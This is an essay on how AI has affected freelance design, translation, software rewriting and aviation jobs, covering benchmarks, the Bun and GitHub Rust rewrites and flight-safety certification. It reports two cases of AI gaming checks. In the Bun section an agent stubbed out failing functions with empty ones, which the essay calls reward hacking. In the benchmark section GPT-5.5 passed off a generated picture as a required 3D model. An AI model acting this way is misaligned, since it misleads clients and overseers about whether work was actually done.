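Artists on Pixiv mostly choose their own subjects. Freelancers usually work to a client's brief, which might specify the length of a video, the file format or the measurements of a room. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves, can meet such briefs. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields including graphic design, animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

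Each agent receives the brief and the client's files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried a checklist for each project but dropped it because no checklist could fully define what counts as correct work for a brief. A design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

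Such a standard is only useful if people agree on how to apply it. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4 percent agreement between evaluators, which sounds decisive but isn't, because almost everything failed. Two judges who each accepted 3 percent of the work at random would agree

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94 percent

of the time. A better sign comes from a second exercise, in which evaluators compared two AI versions of the same project. They could prefer either version or call a tie, and they agreed 57 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. They chose opposite versions in only about 6 percent of cases. People evidently do share a sense of what a client would want, even in design.

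In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects to that standard. The evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 36 percent, corrupted or unusable files in 18 percent and inconsistencies in 15 percent. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. One typical failure was a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Another was a house whose appearance changed between views, the same fault that kept AI out of comics in 2022. The few successes were mostly creative work, such as logos, advertising images and sound effects for a retro video game, but they also included reports and code for interactive charts.

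Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, Import AI (2026) reported 16.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That result covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If the model had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6 percent. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives it 15.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement came from a set-up in which a second AI acts as a demanding client and sends work back for revision.

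Even at the best score, giving AI whole projects indiscriminately isn't yet cheap. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt used it all, each acceptable project would cost 150/0.158, or about $950, while the professionals had charged $633 on average. Checking each attempt took an evaluator about 11 minutes in the original study, which adds $72 per acceptable project at the earlier cost model's rate of $60 an hour. However, actual spending was below the limit, and a sensible client would give AI only the kinds of project it does well, where the savings could be large.

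Checking the work is also harder than it looks. For one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and submitted a handsome picture from an image generator in its place. A checker had to open the 3D file to catch the fake, and anyone who judged the picture by eye, as a16z's user does, would have accepted it. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as the human judges did.

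Freelance designers had suffered losses since 2022 as clients stopped posting jobs, even though AI still failed more than 97 percent of the index's projects in late 2025. One reason is that clients can change the brief, while the index holds it fixed. A café owner who wanted an illustrated menu in six matching parts may settle for one AI picture at the top. Upwork told investors that in early 2026 AI was hitting contracts of $500 or less, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), and the index's median project falls within that range. The professionals in the study had also completed 89 earlier jobs on average and may have offered some of their better work, when many clients would have accepted less.

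The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and some work that is hard to evaluate, such as back-end programming. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

An employer's own standard can be stricter still. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on the regular work of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, and the staff would have rejected or revised the AI's work on every task. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart,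 while the human designer's was clean and simple. But the researchers had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try and Epoch had already begun to automate it. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those two newer models also fell short of the standard for employees.

Design roughly follows the pattern that a16z's reasoning implies. AI first took over loosely specified jobs that needed a single picture, while work that has to match a detailed brief has lasted longer. The 2022 post didn't account for how much paid art has to match such a brief.

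### Translators

Translators appear to have been no safer from generative AI than illustrators. By a16z's reasoning they should have been, because a translation can be plainly wrong, as when it drops the word "not". In a January 2024 survey of members of Britain's Society of Authors, 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members chose whether to reply, but both trades answered the same survey, so the comparison is more useful than either figure alone.

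Machine translation was also in use long before chatbots. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that, without it, the United States would have added about 28,000 more translating jobs between 2010 and 2023. They compared local areas with higher and lower use of Google Translate, so most of the effect they measured came before chatbots. On Upwork, job posts in 2025 fell by 20 percent for translation, 32 percent for writing, and 27 percent for IT and networking, according to figures from the data firm Vollna that 虎嗅网 cites. These are raw changes without a comparison group, and they may include a general decline in the site's business.

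Translators lost work despite the clear standard because many clients can tolerate an error. The cost model makes this concrete. Suppose a person charges $30 to translate a page and makes a serious error on 1 page in 100, while AI translates it for almost nothing and makes one on 5 in 100. A client who uses the AI's page unchecked saves money as long as

(0.05 − 0.01) × harm per error < $30,

that is, as long as a serious error costs less than $750. A shop with 10,000 product descriptions is far below that figure, since a mistake may cost it a refund. A company signing a contract may be far above it. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same rate of error can end one translator's work and hardly affect another's.

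Literary translation is harder to place. A novel has many acceptable translations, and a clumsy sentence doesn't injure anyone, so a publisher of cheap fiction may accept many flaws. But a dictionary can't settle every choice. The headline of MANGA Watch's *「だってばよ」はどう訳す？* (2026), a report on how manga publishers are adopting AI, means "How do you translate 'dattebayo'?" The word is the verbal tic of the young ninja Naruto and means almost nothing by itself. The English cartoon translated it as "Believe it!" An AI can suggest a dozen alternatives in seconds, but someone who knows the character has to choose one and use it in every volume. As with the comic panels, the difficult requirement is consistency over a long work, and that may not protect translators for long either.

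In legal and medical translation, the law often requires a person to do or check the work. US immigration authorities accept a foreign-language document only with an English translation that a translator has certified as complete and accurate. A 2024 US health department rule required hospitals and insurers to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation of critical text, such as documents that affect a patient's rights or where accuracy is essential.

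The health rule gives translators limited protection, because it requires a person to review the translation but not to write it. A hospital can comply by paying someone to correct a machine's draft, at the lower rates that agencies already offer for such work. Translators can therefore keep a role under a strict standard and still be paid less. The employment figures above don't separate bulk, literary, legal and medical translators, so they can't show whether bulk work goes first and certified work last. That order is a plausible prediction based on the consequences of errors in each kind of work.

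### Work that has to be human-made

A better model can draw a matching panel, follow a brief or translate a contract correctly. A requirement that a person made the work may last longer than any standard of quality, because improving the model doesn't help to meet it.

Shueisha, one of Japan's largest manga publishers, runs a contest for newcomers on its site Jump Rookie. Anyone can post a manga there, and readers vote each month for a winner whom Shueisha publishes professionally. Automaton's *Shonen Jump publisher disqualifies AI-generated manga* reports that an AI-generated entry recently came first in the vote and Shueisha disqualified it. The disqualification protected the runner-up but overrode the readers' preference.

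Copyright gives publishers a financial reason for such rules. In the United States, it protects only what humans create. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 when it refused protection to a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of the resulting picture. In 2023, the office protected the text and arrangement of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, which were Kris Kashtanova's work, but not the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney.

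A publisher that hopes to sell toys, films and translations of a character needs the right to stop others from copying it, so it has good reason to pay a person to draw it. A firm that wants a picture for next week's newsletter has little reason to care whether someone copies it. Copyright therefore protects artists mainly where a picture has lasting commercial value. Even there, a person doesn't have to do all the work, since someone who substantially redraws or arranges AI pictures can own what they contributed.

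Audiences might also insist on human work, but they often can't recognise it. In 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 1,634 people to tell poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT. Participants were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, people rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, whether or not it had. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues found a similar bias with paintings in 2023. All the pictures came from AI, but people gave higher marks to those randomly labelled as human work, especially for depth of meaning and worth.

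These experiments showed people the label and asked for their opinion, whereas customers also think about things such as the price and the story. Kazuaki Ishibashi, a manga author and editor, noticed that reviews of the AI bestseller were not particularly heated and that readers didn't seem to care who had drawn it. He suspects that perhaps only creators care, according to Automaton's *AI-generated manga becomes top-ranked in Japan’s biggest e-book store* (2026). AI pictures also took a large share of sales on the stock-image site, even though sellers had to label them.

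## What happened to software rewriting, where errors are costly?

A payroll program that loses one of its rules pays somebody the wrong amount, which is more serious than a clumsy comic panel. The 2022 forecast therefore predicted that AI would displace programming late. This was reasonable given that year's tools, because Copilot suggested only a few lines at a time and the programmer had to read each suggestion. Appenzeller and colleagues quoted Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, who found that in languages he knew well, turning the model's average code into code he trusted was much slower than writing it from scratch.

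Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) found in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that 40 percent of the code Copilot wrote was vulnerable. They tested a preview version on 89 unfinished programs, each chosen because an obvious way to finish it could contain a well-known security weakness. Copilot offered up to 25 completions for each, which gave 1,689 programs. In a typical example of such a weakness, a shopping-list program asks how many items the user wants and reserves that much memory without checking the answer. If the user types a negative number, the program can read it as an enormous one.

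The 40 percent rate applies to risky situations, so it probably overstates how often ordinary Copilot code was vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues also didn't test whether the programs worked, so some of the other 60 percent may have been unusable. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) cites a later analysis of Copilot code in real GitHub projects, which found security issues in 24.5 percent of the JavaScript snippets. Both figures are out of date because they describe a tool that completed snippets, whereas the agents of 2026 can work for days, run tests and fix what fails.

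### The old program as the answer key

A team rewriting a program can check the new version against the old one, which already gives the right answers, or at least the answers people rely on. The team collects inputs, runs the old program on them and saves the outputs. An AI model translates the code, and software runs the translation on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Each mismatch goes back to the model to fix, until none remain. Nobody has to work out the correct output by hand, so testing a million inputs takes little more human work than testing a hundred.

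Suppose a shop's loyalty scheme gives one point per dollar, rounded to the nearest point, and takes points back after a refund. The program is written in JavaScript and uses JavaScript's rounding function. A model translates it into Rust, a newer language. Its first attempt converts the amount to a whole number, which in Rust cuts off the cents. This fails the tests, so the model switches to Rust's rounding function, and every test passes.

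| Amount | Old program | First translation | Second translation | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.30 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| $2.50 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| $2.70 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| −$2.50 (a refund) | −2 | −2 | −3 | No |

JavaScript rounds halves up, so −2.5 becomes −2, but Rust rounds them away from zero, so −2.5 becomes −3. The second translation therefore passes despite an error that, by luck, the first didn't have.

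Replaying real transactions would help if there were enough of them. If 2 percent of transactions are refunds and one refund in 100 ends in exactly 50 cents, one transaction in 5,000 exposes the error. The chance that 1,000 transactions all miss it is

(1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82,

while for 20,000 transactions it is about 0.02.

Comparing the two programs can't show whether the old one was right. Under the old rules, a customer who buys something for $2.50 and returns it keeps a point, which looks like a bug that the new version has accidentally fixed. Somebody has to decide which behavior to keep.

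*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that automates much of this procedure. The add-on extracts the old program's rules, with references to the code they came from, and the user approves a plan before the rewriting starts. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the two versions may differ in the last decimal places, and the tool accepts differences up to a declared limit. It also plants deliberate defects to check whether the tests detect them. In the loyalty scheme, a planted change to the rounding of refunds would have passed every test and exposed the gap. The tool then labels the result proven, partly proven or not proven, though even "proven" means only that the two versions agreed on a finite set of inputs.

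A rewrite may also have to preserve things outside the code. When Mark Downie moved his blogging software to a newer framework, old web addresses still had to work and users needed to log in with their existing passwords (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release it twice it can crash. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes or prevents them by releasing memory automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes moving Bun to Rust with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he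 had an interest in the model's success.

He first spent about three hours with the model on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. The model then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448. Two other copies reviewed each change without seeing the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found that the new code released memory that another library was still using.

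None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and Claude began removing some by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. This is reward hacking, and Sumner stopped it within hours by tightening the reviewers' instructions.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could be run on the Rust version without being changed. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. After confirming by hand that the tests were really running, Sumner adopted the new version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The whole job took 11 days.

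The change added just over a million lines, which would take a person about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read once at 500 lines an hour. By the 2022 reasoning, that reading should have cancelled most of the saving. Sumner compared a lot of the old and new code side by side, but he spent most of his time monitoring the agents and correcting their instructions, and relied on the tests and AI reviewers to check the rest.

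The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, and the team has fixed them all. Most of these bugs, like the rounding error, came from code that looks alike in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions, so some web pages failed to update while a developer edited them. The bug didn't appear in the debugging version. In another, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit.

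By July, the preview of the new version had also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, and it ran 2 to 5 percent faster. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the young Sumner took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre engineering results. If that is fair, the old Bun may have been easy to improve. But the new version is in serious use. Claude Code has run on it since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun's version number in his copy of Claude Code.

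### GitHub's slower route

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent while continuing to release it. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner Microsoft, led the work and described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by his accounting, the rewrite took about $120,000 of AI use and roughly three weeks of his own time, spread over three and a half months. Teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026), so the popular headline that a single engineer did it is true only in a narrow sense.

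| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| People | One engineer | One engineer for most of it, plus a team |
| AI use | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |
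| How the new code went in | All at once | In 128 batches, with 135 releases on the way |

According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub used automated tests and human review, and released the new Rust code in batches that were linked to the old program until they had replaced it. A fault that appears after a batch is released probably comes from the part that has just changed, which makes it easier to find. But the batches averaged more than 6,000 lines, and each would take over 12 hours to read at the rate above. Jovanović states in a heading that no human read all 800,000 lines of Rust.

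Microsoft similarly moved the core software of Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust while the product was live (Jaloza, 2026, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*).

Anthropic and Microsoft both sell AI coding tools, and companies seldom publish accounts of failed rewrites, so these cases show that large rewrites can work but not how often they do. Records that include rejected work are a better guide to how often AI coding succeeds. Microsoft's team for .NET, a platform many businesses build software on, received 878 proposed changes from a Copilot agent over ten months and accepted 535. The success rate was 84.7 percent for clean-up and removal but 54.5 percent for making code faster, according to a summary on daily.dev. Clean-up should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so existing tests can check most of it. Better instructions raised the agent's overall success rate from 41.7 to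 about 71 percent.

Uber has automated code clean-up on a larger scale. Its engineers put new features behind switches called feature flags, and the flags and unused code remain after a feature becomes permanent. A system of AI agents and fixed rules has removed more than 16,000 flags and over a million lines of code, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). Each change passes an independent automatic check before the team that owns the code reviews it.

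### Rebuilding old games

Game fans use an even stricter check when they reconstruct a game's source code. A finished game contains machine code, which a processor can run but people can hardly read. In matching decompilation, volunteers write readable C code until a compiler turns it into the same machine code, byte for byte. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes how contributors working with Claude Code decompiled 51 percent of a 2001 Game Boy Advance game.

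Identical machine code behaves identically on the same machine, so comparing the bytes rules out the rare differences that tests can miss, even after a million matching inputs. The comparison doesn't assess readability. A developer Willison quotes says a good match should also look like code that a programmer of the period would plausibly have written, which can't be confirmed by comparing bytes.

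Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take volunteers years. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a website that tracks their progress, announced that it was winding down. Its founder, Luke Street, said recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could speed up the work considerably with guidance and review (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The site has closed its public index and takes no new projects, but it still tracks existing ones (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*).

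Street mostly complained about how people used AI. Some copied unfinished projects and had AI complete them without contributing anything useful to the originals. Others rushed out barely working versions for modern computers. Many of these come from static recompilation, which translates a game's machine code directly and never produces readable source, so nobody learns how the game works. Learning was one of the volunteers' main reasons for decompiling games, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). AI took over work that these volunteers enjoyed but weren't paid for, so this isn't displacement as defined here.

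### Old business systems and C

Microsoft advertised a job with the goal of replacing about a billion lines of C and C++, older languages used mostly for fast software, with Rust by 2030. Its slogan was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line system in months, and warns that board members in government and finance would love to believe it. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* notes that Microsoft later described the plan as a long-term research project, and doubts that such automatic translation will ever be possible.

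Bun's rewrite beat the slogan's pace, with 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 1.5 million a month. It is also good evidence about C, because C and Zig both leave memory management to the programmer. C code rarely states which part of a program should release a piece of memory, and a translator has to work that out before Rust's compiler will accept the code as safe. The translator can avoid this by using "unsafe" blocks, which allow operations the compiler can't check, but they keep some of the risk that the move to Rust was meant to remove. In July about 4 percent of Bun's Rust code was in such blocks, often to call the C and C++ libraries that Bun still uses.

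The warning about government and finance is harder to dismiss. The Bun rewrite had over a million checks and an engineer who had written the original, while an old benefits system may have few tests and its engineers may have retired. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026), Osmani writes that the code of such systems no longer fully describes how they behave, because other teams depend on things that nobody wrote down. For example, another department's program might rely on a nightly file being in alphabetical order. A rewrite that produces the same records in a different order could pass a comparison of the records and still break that program.

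Recorded inputs can make up for some missing tests, but only for situations that occurred during the recording. Transactions recorded in June won't test the rules for closing the accounts in December. Running the old and new systems side by side for a year would, but then the project takes at least a year, however fast the AI writes code. Anthropic sells AI agents for this work, but its *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that although agents can finish in months, managing the change still determines how fast the project can go.

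Some companies have successfully used AI to rewrite business software. Haim Ari, of the advertising company Start.io, describes rewriting a large Java system that bids for advertising space in real time. He had AI document the old code, set explicit criteria for completion, and let Claude keep working until the new system matched the old. Wrong bids usually cost little and are noticed quickly, whereas a wrong pension can go unnoticed for decades. This rewrite is therefore weaker evidence about pension systems than the size of the program might suggest.

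### What a passing test leaves open

Security is hard to test by comparison because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to try. After the tests passed, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also began fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it fails. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people review. The translation also copied an old error that let Bun write just past the end of a block of memory, which attackers can sometimes exploit. The Zig version had no check against this on Mac and Linux, but the Rust version crashed instead of allowing the write.

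AI-written tests can also be wrong. About two thirds of the lines that the Copilot agent added to .NET were tests, and such tests may record incorrect behaviour as correct, according to the summary on daily.dev. A model that wrote tests for the loyalty scheme from its own Rust version would list −3 as the right answer for the refund. A rewrite can avoid this by taking the expected answers from the old program, but new software has no earlier version to check against. Software that flies an aircraft also has to satisfy a regulator, which takes more than passing tests.

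a16z's point about the long tail is still partly right. Engineer's Codex observes that agents miss exactly the hidden behaviour of an old system. Babushka (2026), in *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business*, calls working code a ledger of bugs that someone has already fixed, since an odd-looking condition often marks a past failure. A faithful line-by-line translation like Bun's carries most of those conditions over. A fresh design based on what the program appears to do may lose them.

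Tests also can't show what a company should build. Engineer's Codex gives the example of new software, where nobody yet knows how the screens should feel or whether a feature is needed. AI makes rewrites cheaper, but even a perfect one may be pointless. Babushka once spent weeks moving his employer's working application to a framework he preferred, and users got the same application at the same speed.

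### Whose work did AI replace?

AI wrote nearly all the code in the Bun rewrite. Sumner estimated that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, but says, "We never would've done that." The team would have kept the Zig version and gone on fixing its bugs. The rewrite therefore added 11 days of work for one engineer rather than replacing three years of paid work. Any loss would have to come from the bug-fixing that is no longer necessary, and the team was short of time for other work anyway.

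The same applies to GitHub. The summary of Toub's post describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents, and the rest of the team kept adding features in the meantime. Engineer's Codex reports that Asana and Airbnb used AI to move their tests to newer tools after long putting the job off. AI could do all of this skilled programming, so exposure was high, but little of it was work anyone was being paid to do.

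In other cases, AI comes closer to replacing work that people would have done anyway. Shopify already had to update its mobile apps, which would have meant a small rewrite. It chose a full rewrite instead, and six engineers rebuilt its Shop app in 12 weeks. Without AI, Uber's engineers would presumably have removed some of the old flags by hand. The clearest losses would probably be among contractors whom banks and governments already pay to move old systems, because those projects are funded and would go ahead without AI. These cases don't show how far this has reduced programmers' employment overall.

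Programmers can also lose work when someone copies the product they sell. A competitor can check its copy against the original program, just as the owner can when rewriting it. Koebler reports that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design software appeared within days of each other in October 2026, and that small software companies say opportunities are becoming scarce. A company that loses its customers to a clone may cut its programmers even if it never uses AI to write code.

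## Why do people still fly airliners while cars begin to drive themselves?

An airliner's autopilot does most of the flying on a typical trip. It holds course and height for hours, and some airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since the 1960s. But autopilots are mostly conventional software that follows rules engineers wrote for responding to the aircraft's instruments. Generative models play little part in flight. The case of pilots is therefore better evidence for or against the general claim that machines take over late where errors are dangerous than it is evidence about generative AI. Self-driving cars are more like generative AI because their software learned much of what it does from examples.

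Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, have covered 271 million miles without a human driver. Airlines still put at least two pilots in every cockpit. A serious error can kill people in either vehicle, so danger alone can't explain the difference.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators tolerate a failure more or less often depending on the harm it would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, sets these limits:

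| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest accepted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one during the working life of all the aircraft of that type. This usually means a rate of one in a billion, though the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times higher as close enough. Whatever the calculation shows, the manufacturer must also assume that any single part can fail and show that no such failure would be catastrophic.

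The number comes from accident statistics of the 1970s, as Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains. Airliners then had about four accidents per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those involved the aircraft's systems, or four per 10 million hours. Regulators set a target of less than one per 10 million hours. They assumed a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, plans to use the same rate for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

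This is much stricter than an airline would need on cost alone. In the earlier invented example, replacing the pilots saved money if the machine added less than one crash per million flights. At two hours per flight, that is one crash per two million hours, which is 500 times the rate the standard allows for a single kind of catastrophic failure.

### Why nobody can prove it by flying

Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing in every hour of flight. The chance that it gets through n hours without a failure is

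(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

After n hours without a failure, p could still be fairly high if the system has been lucky. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have given such a clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 hours can be 95 percent confident that the system fails less than once per 1,000 hours. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, the tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would log 8.76 million hours a year, so the test would take roughly 340 years. If the system failed once during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

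Even when engineers fix each fault they find, software can take far too long to reach the aviation standard, because each remaining bug is rarer than the last. Butler and Finelli examined this problem for NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, one after another, and its failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than a tenth of one percent. If that progress continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after programmers removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

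A large data centre could probably simulate 3 billion hours of flight today, but the results would be only as good as the simulator's treatment of events that hardly ever happen, which are the ones that matter here.

### Evidence about the design

Certification therefore relies heavily on how engineers built the aircraft. Duplication is the simplest example. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, and a second one can take over. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

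1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which is ten times better than the standard. By the rule of three, showing that one computer is that reliable takes 300,000 hours, or about four months with 100 of them on test benches. The claim about one in a billion then rests on a feasible test plus an argument that the failures really are independent.

That argument is weak for software. Two copies of a program contain the same bugs and will fail together. An airline could pay separate teams to write separate versions, but Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can show by experiment that such versions fail independently at these very low rates. Different programmers may well make mistakes on the same difficult case.

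The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. It acknowledges that complex systems have too many possible states for this to be possible or practical, so it points manufacturers to what it calls development assurance. Engineers write down what the system must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and show that the design meets them. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. It gives the regulator reasons to believe that few errors have survived, but it is slow and expensive, and it does not measure how often the software will fail.

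Those reasons can be wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after a false reading from one sensor caused conventional software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. After the crashes, Congress instructed the FAA to have manufacturers document how their systems can fail and how quickly pilots would need to react, and the FAA's 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

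Learned models fit this method badly. In a conventional program, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that meet it and to the tests of those lines. But the behaviour of a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image comes from millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the ones that deal with a wet runway at dusk. Nobody can write a complete description of what a runway looks like either, which is why engineers train a network to find it.

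EASA (2026) describes the same difficulty in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. It adds that a learned model can be sensitive to updates and to changes in its surroundings or data, and that people may trust it too much or too little. The agency therefore asks for evidence about the training as well as the product, including how the developers selected and labelled the data and whether the data are representative. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and calls "black box" systems unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

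In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they prepare the industry for AI that assists people or works with them. A second proposal is meant to fit the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA also plans for a more advanced level at which AI works with little or no human intervention, but it expects the uses of the next few years to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

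Aviation may use generative AI for office work before using it in the cockpit. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if its outputs are fully and independently verified. An engineer could then let a model draft tests for flight software, since the existing process would check them anyway.

### Fewer pilots, or none

Some cockpit jobs have disappeared despite the dangers of flying. In the 1950s a long-distance airliner might carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. By the 1990s, better instruments and conventional automation had replaced the first three on nearly all new airliners, but the two pilots have proved harder to replace.

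European rules require at least two pilots on large commercial aeroplanes, and US rules require two on airline flights. EASA has studied two ways to relax this. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Under single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the entire flight. Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns sleeping. If extended minimum-crew operations let an airline use only two, it would save a lot of pilots' work.

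The researchers concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. They worried that a lone pilot might fall ill or asleep unnoticed, and that a colleague woken for an emergency would be groggy. A lone pilot also has nobody to cross-check a setting, and eventually has to use the toilet. These problems come mostly from leaving one human alone, so they are less relevant to whether software could fly without any pilots.

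EASA now plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that takes over some of the work and monitors the crew's alertness, and to use it first on flights with two pilots. It would reconsider smaller crews only if the results on those flights were good.

Pilots' unions had campaigned against the change. The European Cockpit Association argued that it would remove highly qualified safety professionals from the flight deck just as growing traffic demanded better safety. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) links EASA's pause to both union opposition and safety concerns. The unions have jobs to protect, but their argument could still be right, and the study came from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, not from the pilots.

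Showing that an aircraft can fly itself is much easier than showing that it will do so safely a billion times. FLYER describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls. Replacing those pilots is difficult because the FAA's guidance lets a manufacturer count on the crew to deal with a failure, as long as the warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload them. The FAA considers it unfeasible to put a number on the crew's own mistakes. To replace the crew, a manufacturer would have to show that its system could do every task now left to them when something fails.

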